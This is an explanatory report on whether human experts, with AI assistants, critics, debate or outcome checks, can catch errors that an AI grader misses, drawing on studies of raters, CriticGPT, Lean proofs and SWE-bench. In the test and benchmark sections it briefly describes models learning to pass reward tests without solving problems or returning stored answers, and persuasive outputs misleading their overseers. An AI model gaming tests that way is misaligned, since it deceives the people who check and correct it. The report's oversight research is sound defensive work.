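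With help, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. The raters and Sonnet were both right or both wrong on about 72% of items without help and 82% with it. For yes-or-no questions, this share is the agreement rate, so a developer could see agreement rise by about ten percentage points while accuracy fell slightly.

Another form of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Raters' accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

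Machine help reduced accuracy most clearly on unsafe plans. Raters who worked alone wrongly accepted about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 19% for those who saw Sonnet's candidates and 15% for those who worked with Gemini.

Showing raters several candidate answers rarely helped them notice when the leading one was wrong, though that was the aim. On two sets of questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. The wrong answers apparently had better justifications.

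Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups without establishing that the assistance caused the differences. The effects also varied a lot. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias, but Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions, where the assistant couldn't search the web. The raters were also not specialists, who might be more confident about overruling a machine, though the results from doctors who received wrong advice in the earlier studies suggest that this confidence has limits.

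### Sources or explanations?

An assistant can do less harm if it shows people evidence and lets them draw their own conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people to mark sentences from Gemini's answers as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

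Raters without help correctly judged 69.3% of the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations reached 73.3%, and this was the only form of help that improved accuracy significantly. When the fact-checker's verdict would have been right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict would have been wrong, accuracy didn't fall (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

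Also showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy further, to about 85%, when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

The gain from quotations alone was only four points, and one significant result among nine kinds of help could be luck. A later round with more raters reached 75.1%, which is some support for the gain, but that round had no unassisted group for comparison. After the raters had practised, their unassisted accuracy rose and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Specialists may resemble these practised raters more than the beginners, so a developer shouldn't assume that a tool that helps crowdworkers will help physicians.

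Si and colleagues earlier found the same trade-off when they directly compared sources with explanations. Participants judged whether claims were true, and the claims had been deliberately written to be hard to check. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, some saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, and some saw ChatGPT argue both sides. The table separates claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict, which it did 78% of the time.

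| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, explanations and sources worked about equally well (74% and 73% correct), but explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. By these figures, explanations work better than sources when more than about 70% of the explanations are right.

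But experts re-grade to find the grader's mistakes, so their accuracy where the grader is wrong matters more than their average accuracy. An explanation that repeats the grader's mistakes is harmful in exactly those cases. People did worse with a wrong explanation than with the claim alone. Adding the sources didn't clearly fix this, even though people took the time to read them.

Arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but weren't significantly better than sources alone. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and said he was fifth when arguing against it. Someone who can't look up the ranking has to decide which argument sounds better, and some people chose the wrong one.

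### A critic that looks for faults

A critic is an assistant that points out specific faults, which an expert can then check. McAleese and colleagues trained one called CriticGPT to find errors in programs written by ChatGPT. It quotes part of the program and identifies the error. In one example, ChatGPT's code was meant to limit file access to a folder called "/safedir" by checking how each file's path began, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

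The researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the location of these errors would be known. The contractors had to make sure an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to spot. Contractors then rated different critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings.

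CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. On errors ChatGPT made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented faults much more often than people did. A critic that makes more comments is more likely to include both the real bug and a false alarm.

Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of them and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's reviews, but they contained fewer invented faults.

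In re-grading, an invented fault is probably less dangerous than a missed one, because an expert who wrongly rejects an output will disagree with a grader that accepted it. But every false alarm takes time to dismiss, and experts who see too many may stop checking alarms.

The experiment measured how good the reviews were, not how often people accepted wrong programs, so it doesn't show how much a critic would lower experts' false positive rate. The programs were also mostly short.

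A little evidence comes from specialists. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, used 13 graders who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving them a summary of each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, that flagged possible gaps but didn't give a verdict. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. This is plausible, since most disagreements between graders came from errors that one of them had overlooked, but the researchers didn't measure the improvement.

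### Why an opposing argument can help

In ordinary re-grading, an expert sees the policy's argument for its own conclusion and no argument against it. Debate experiments compare this situation, which researchers call consultancy, with one in which two advisers argue for different answers and a judge decides.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate between AI systems, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after advice from a single AI. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident, whether they were right or wrong.

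*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a similar advantage on reading questions. The advisers could see the passage but the judges could not, and a lone adviser argued for the right answer only half the time. Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a lone adviser. The experiment also compared human advisers with less skilled AI ones, and found that the more skilled advisers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they advised alone. If training makes a policy more persuasive, it could therefore reduce the accuracy of experts who read only the policy's answer, while doing much less harm to experts who also hear from an equally capable critic.

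Other experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer, but these arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole passage. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments as with them. The debate format that Jain and colleagues tried didn't help either.

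These results may differ because the judges could see different evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate has worked best when judges can't see the decisive evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate outperformed a single adviser in that situation, but the advantage shrinks when judges can see the evidence. Part of the benefit of debate may therefore come from the advisers finding relevant evidence for the judge.

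An adviser who is wrong half the time can make people less accurate than they would be alone, so if people do better with debate than with that adviser, that doesn't prove debate is better than no help.

An opposing argument can still help an expert in a way that more time with one argument can't. The expert only has to check an alleged error in one place, rather than search the whole answer and everything it relies on for an unknown one. In the bicarbonate case, a physician might reread the 400 mEq answer several times and keep finding it sensible. If a critic pointed out that the answer recommends correcting only part of the deficit at first but then gives more than half of the full 780 mEq, the physician could check that in seconds.

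The same goes for evidence that an answer leaves out. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, rereading the misleading quotation about the Belphins wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but an opponent could have quoted the part of the story that explains the quotation.

Machine help works only if experts still check the answer themselves. Elasky and colleagues found this using language models as judges on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject noticeably more correct ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less after seeing the critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence.

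Further rounds of argument made no difference in that experiment, so a developer may be able to skip the debate and show experts a single good critique. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used model judges. Their accuracy on hard questions was 56.7% with one adviser, 62.0% with a separate adviser for each side and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of the gain therefore came from hearing both sides, without either responding to the other. Nobody has shown that the same is true for human experts.

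### Does the assistant share the grader's blind spots?

If an assistant comes from the same family of models as the grader, it may miss the same errors. Experts who rely on it will then miss them too, and they will agree with the grader more often because both missed the same errors. The problem is worse if the policy also belongs to that family, since the assistant may be prone to the policy's mistakes and so fail to catch them.

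The lenient same-family judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is some evidence for this worry, but choosing another company's model may not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly right and wrong answers coincided, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (they always coincide). The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, and 0.41 for a model and people working alone. Unassisted people were therefore the more independent check, but they lost part of that independence when a model helped them.

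However, a related model can still find errors that people miss. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, and McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to search for faults in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor checked the data again with its critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor checked without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of the difference arose because CriticGPT had selected suspicious cases, and some contractors may have believed faults it invented. But CriticGPT would probably not have produced this result if it shared all of ChatGPT's blind spots.

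Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether o4-mini's summaries biased the graders by comparing the model's verdicts with theirs. Agreement didn't change significantly after the graders began to see the summaries, so the researchers concluded that there was no bias. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the summaries could have helped graders catch some of o4-mini's errors while leading them to repeat others, with little overall change in agreement.

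Verdicts that experts reach with a model's help can also distort later tests of a grader. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026), mathematicians read submitted proofs in full and graded them with help from summaries and lists of issues by Claude and GPT models. The researchers then treated their verdicts as correct when testing automatic judges, which were also Claude and GPT models. If a summary led a mathematician to overlook an error, a judge that missed the same error would be counted as right.

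A developer can test an assistant directly by giving experts outputs that the grader accepted but that are known to be wrong, then comparing how many are rejected by experts with the assistant and by experts without it. An assistant that raises experts' overall accuracy but makes them reject fewer of these outputs leaves them less useful for checking the grader.

Experts can record their own verdict before they see any help, as the participants in *EduPanel* did, and then revise it. The developer can calculate the agreement rate from the first verdicts, which the assistant hasn't influenced, and use the revised ones to look for errors the experts missed on their own.

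## What do outcome checks catch that experts miss?

Even with plenty of time and a good assistant, experts judge most outputs by reading them, so a persuasive output can mislead them. An outcome check tests what happens when somebody uses the output. A developer can run a program on hidden tests, have software check a proof, carry out a plan or follow a patient's case. The result doesn't depend on how well the output reads, so it can show that an expert's verdict was wrong. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, some programs that had passed the evaluators' own tests failed the official ones.

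### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how experts' opinions of a research idea change after someone carries it out. The ideas came from an earlier study in which researchers and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers scored these proposals without knowing which ones came from the system.

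Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they could change details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

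| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas went from a clear lead to slightly behind, but with so few projects, the final deficit could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that their lead disappeared. Scores before execution were also mostly poor predictors of scores afterwards. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most even tended to excite them less after execution.

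The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some said so. Reviewers who examined the executed project could see whether it had. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than prompting a model to be empathetic. Reviewers of executed projects also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Some of these faults were presumably visible in the proposal, so part of the benefit came from having a concrete project to examine.

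The researchers might have carried out the AI ideas less well. They spent less time on them (94 hours on average, against 113), but reviewers gave both groups of ideas almost the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Six AI ideas lost an expensive part of their plan, which could also explain the result, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. One of the six had impressed reviewers because native speakers of several languages would judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead.

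This outcome check still relied on people reading papers, so good writing could have influenced the final scores too, although the reviewers also had experimental results to read. The study shows that specialists can overrate an AI system's ideas, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes this worse, because nobody had trained the system to please these reviewers.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

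Experts can be wrong even about work they have just done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI. The margin of error runs from 2% to 39% longer, so even at the most favourable end AI slowed them down. These programmers weren't grading outputs, but a re-grader who has to say whether an answer would be useful in practice makes a similar judgement with much less experience of the result.

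The finding about speed soon became dated. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes METR's second experiment, which used newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Re-grading would go wrong in the same way if a developer checked outcomes only where it was convenient.

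### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has the strictest outcome check. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software verifies every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, barring a bug in the checker.

The reader therefore doesn't have to follow the argument. As Sorani and colleagues point out, the reader only needs to inspect the definitions, the assumptions and the theorem statement. This can save a lot of reading. The ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026 fill 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze.

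The assumptions need inspecting because a Lean file can compile even if its author has added an unproved one or marked a missing step with "sorry". Software can easily list these gaps. It is harder to tell whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked people to translate problems and their proofs into Lean. One problem was to count the ways two 1 × 2 dominoes and two 1 × 1 dominoes can cover a 2 × 3 board. The answer is 11 if pieces of the same size are interchangeable, but 44 if every piece counts as different. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer, because each is true under one reading of the problem.

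The seven participants all had some experience with Lean, and each translated three problems with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of getting both the statement and the proof right by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 20 points. A few participants got only one of the two right, and some of these had correctly proved a statement that didn't match the problem.

Another participant had to find all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), meaning all whole numbers x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. The participant proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. Lean can't detect this mistake, because the statement the participant proved is true. It would also accept a proof that every solution is a whole number, which is true but doesn't identify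 the solutions. Members of the research team had to find such mistakes by reading the translations, and they describe this grading as inherently subjective.

People who attempt research problems make these mistakes too. Sorani and colleagues evaluated four Lean submissions for one open conjecture in their competition. One was a complete and correct proof, one proved only part of the result, and two didn't formalise the theorem at all. Lean still leaves work for an expert, but it makes that work easier, because an expert can usually compare a formal statement with the original question much faster than they can check a long proof.

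The bigger obstacle is translating proofs into a form a computer can check. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. This may be changing quickly. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took only another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

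Barkallah and colleagues suggest a compromise for proofs that nobody can formalise in reasonable time. A language model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks each one separately. In one competition proof, this exposed a step that had turned "S cannot contain both d and −d" into the much stronger claim that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. At the same rate of false alarms, the method found more errors than ordinary grading by a language model. But a language model still makes the judgement, so the method may share the grader's blind spots, which Lean doesn't.

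### 722 manuscripts, some with formal proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. A proof checker is better than a tired reader at catching this kind of error. Lean would have rejected any formal step that depended on the wrong sign.

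Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about those without a Lean proof.

The results with Lean proofs don't show how many of the others are right. A false result can't have a valid formal proof, so if OpenAI tried to formalise everything and succeeded with 42%, those results would all be correct however many errors the rest contained. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts don't give an error rate either, because nobody has checked all the others equally carefully. To estimate how many of the unformalised results are wrong, someone would have to pick some at random and determine whether each is correct.

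### When tests are wrong

Running tests takes much less effort than writing formal proofs, but a program can pass them and still be unacceptable. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, a model has to change the project's code, and the change counts as a success if it passes a set of tests.

METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they approved only 68% of the 47 human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the projects had already accepted.

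Some of these rejections were for poor code quality, which the tests don't measure. A change that works but is hard to maintain isn't wrong in the same sense as a dangerous dose. But maintainers also rejected changes that broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem, and in those cases the experts caught errors that the outcome check had missed. Human contributors can usually revise their work after criticism, but the AI systems couldn't, so many of the rejected changes might have been easy to fix.

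Tests can also reject correct programs. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used a different name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It had picked ones that its model often failed to solve, and flawed tests are more common among those. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still a lot, especially since experienced programmers had screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair tests. The outcome check relied partly on these experts' work, so it contained flaws they had missed.

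OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems and solutions. A fix reproduced from that data may work, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on a new problem.

If the same tests provide the reward, the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task. It might even recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. A developer should keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the grader and the experts. An expert who reads the code may also notice stored answers that even many tests the model trained on would miss.

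### Outcomes that are slow, expensive or unclear

Carrying out the 43 research ideas took about 4,400 hours of skilled work. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, this comes to about $114,000, or roughly $2,600 per idea, not counting computing or reviews. Few developers could afford to repeat this for every checkpoint.

The delay is just as much of a problem, because the policy that proposed an idea may be many versions out of date by the end of the idea's three-month outcome check. The results can still show which kinds of idea experts tend to overrate, and the developer can use these ideas later as known-answer items. But the results arrive too late to help the developer decide whether to continue a training run.

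In medicine, luck also affects the outcome. The man in the bicarbonate case might recover after receiving 400 mEq, and another patient might die after the recommended 150. A developer would therefore need many similar cases to tell good advice from bad. Doctors also can't give patients a treatment they believe is harmful just to see what happens, so outcomes exist mainly for advice that somebody has already approved.

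Using old cases whose outcome is known is safer. The developer removes everything that happened after a certain day, asks the policy for a diagnosis, and compares it with the later biopsy. This works less well for treatments, because the record shows how the patient did on the treatment they received, not on the one the policy recommends. As with the programming problems, the policy must not have seen the cases in training.

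Some tasks have no outcome that reliably shows whether the answer was good. A lawyer can give sound advice and lose the case, and a bad memo may never cause trouble. The developer can still check parts of such an answer, such as whether the cited judgments exist and whether the sums add up. But experts may be much better at spotting an invented citation than a weak argument, so their error rate on the checkable parts may not apply to the rest.

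### How to estimate experts' errors from a few outcomes

When outcome checks are expensive, a developer can apply them to a small random sample of the outputs that experts have graded. The sample has to include outputs the experts rejected as well as ones they approved.

Suppose experts grade 1,000 outputs from one checkpoint and approve 700. The developer randomly selects 100 of the approved outputs and 50 of the rejected ones and establishes whether each is actually correct. (The numbers are invented.)

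| Experts' verdict | Outputs | Checked | Experts were wrong | Estimated mistakes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 100 | 25 | 175 |
| Rejected | 300 | 50 | 5 | 30 |

A quarter of the approved outputs that the developer checked were wrong, which suggests about 175 wrong ones among all 700. A tenth of the rejected outputs it checked were correct, which suggests about 30 correct ones among all 300. The estimated number of correct outputs is therefore 700 − 175 + 30 = 555, or about 55.5% of the total, although the experts approved 70%.

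The same figures give the experts' false positive rate. Of 445 wrong outputs, the experts approved 175, or about 39%, and rejected the other 270. The 25% in the table is lower because it is the share of approved outputs that are wrong. Mistaking it for the false positive rate would make these experts look considerably more reliable than they are.

With this sample, the estimate that 55.5% of outputs are correct has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the false positive rate has a margin of about 9 points. If the developer had ignored the experts and checked 150 random outputs, the margin for the share of correct outputs would have been 8 points. Matching the combined method without the experts would take about 210 outcome checks, so in this example the experts' verdicts reduce the number of checks needed by about 60. More accurate experts would reduce it further.

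This approach avoids the main weakness of planted errors because the policy itself made every mistake in the sample. The resulting error rates can go into the correction formula for other outputs from the same checkpoint.

If the developer checked only 20 approved outputs and five turned out to be wrong, the margin of error would be 19 points. The check would be enough to show that the experts are making mistakes, but not whether they are making more than before.

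The outcome check can also be wrong, and the method then counts the check's errors as the experts'. In the example, the developer could have someone review the 30 outputs on which the experts and the outcome check disagreed. If ten of the 25 approved programs that failed their tests turned out to be correct, the share of wrong outputs among the approved ones would fall from 25% to 15%. The developer should also have some of the other 120 reviewed, because a program that passes its tests and satisfies an expert may still be wrong.
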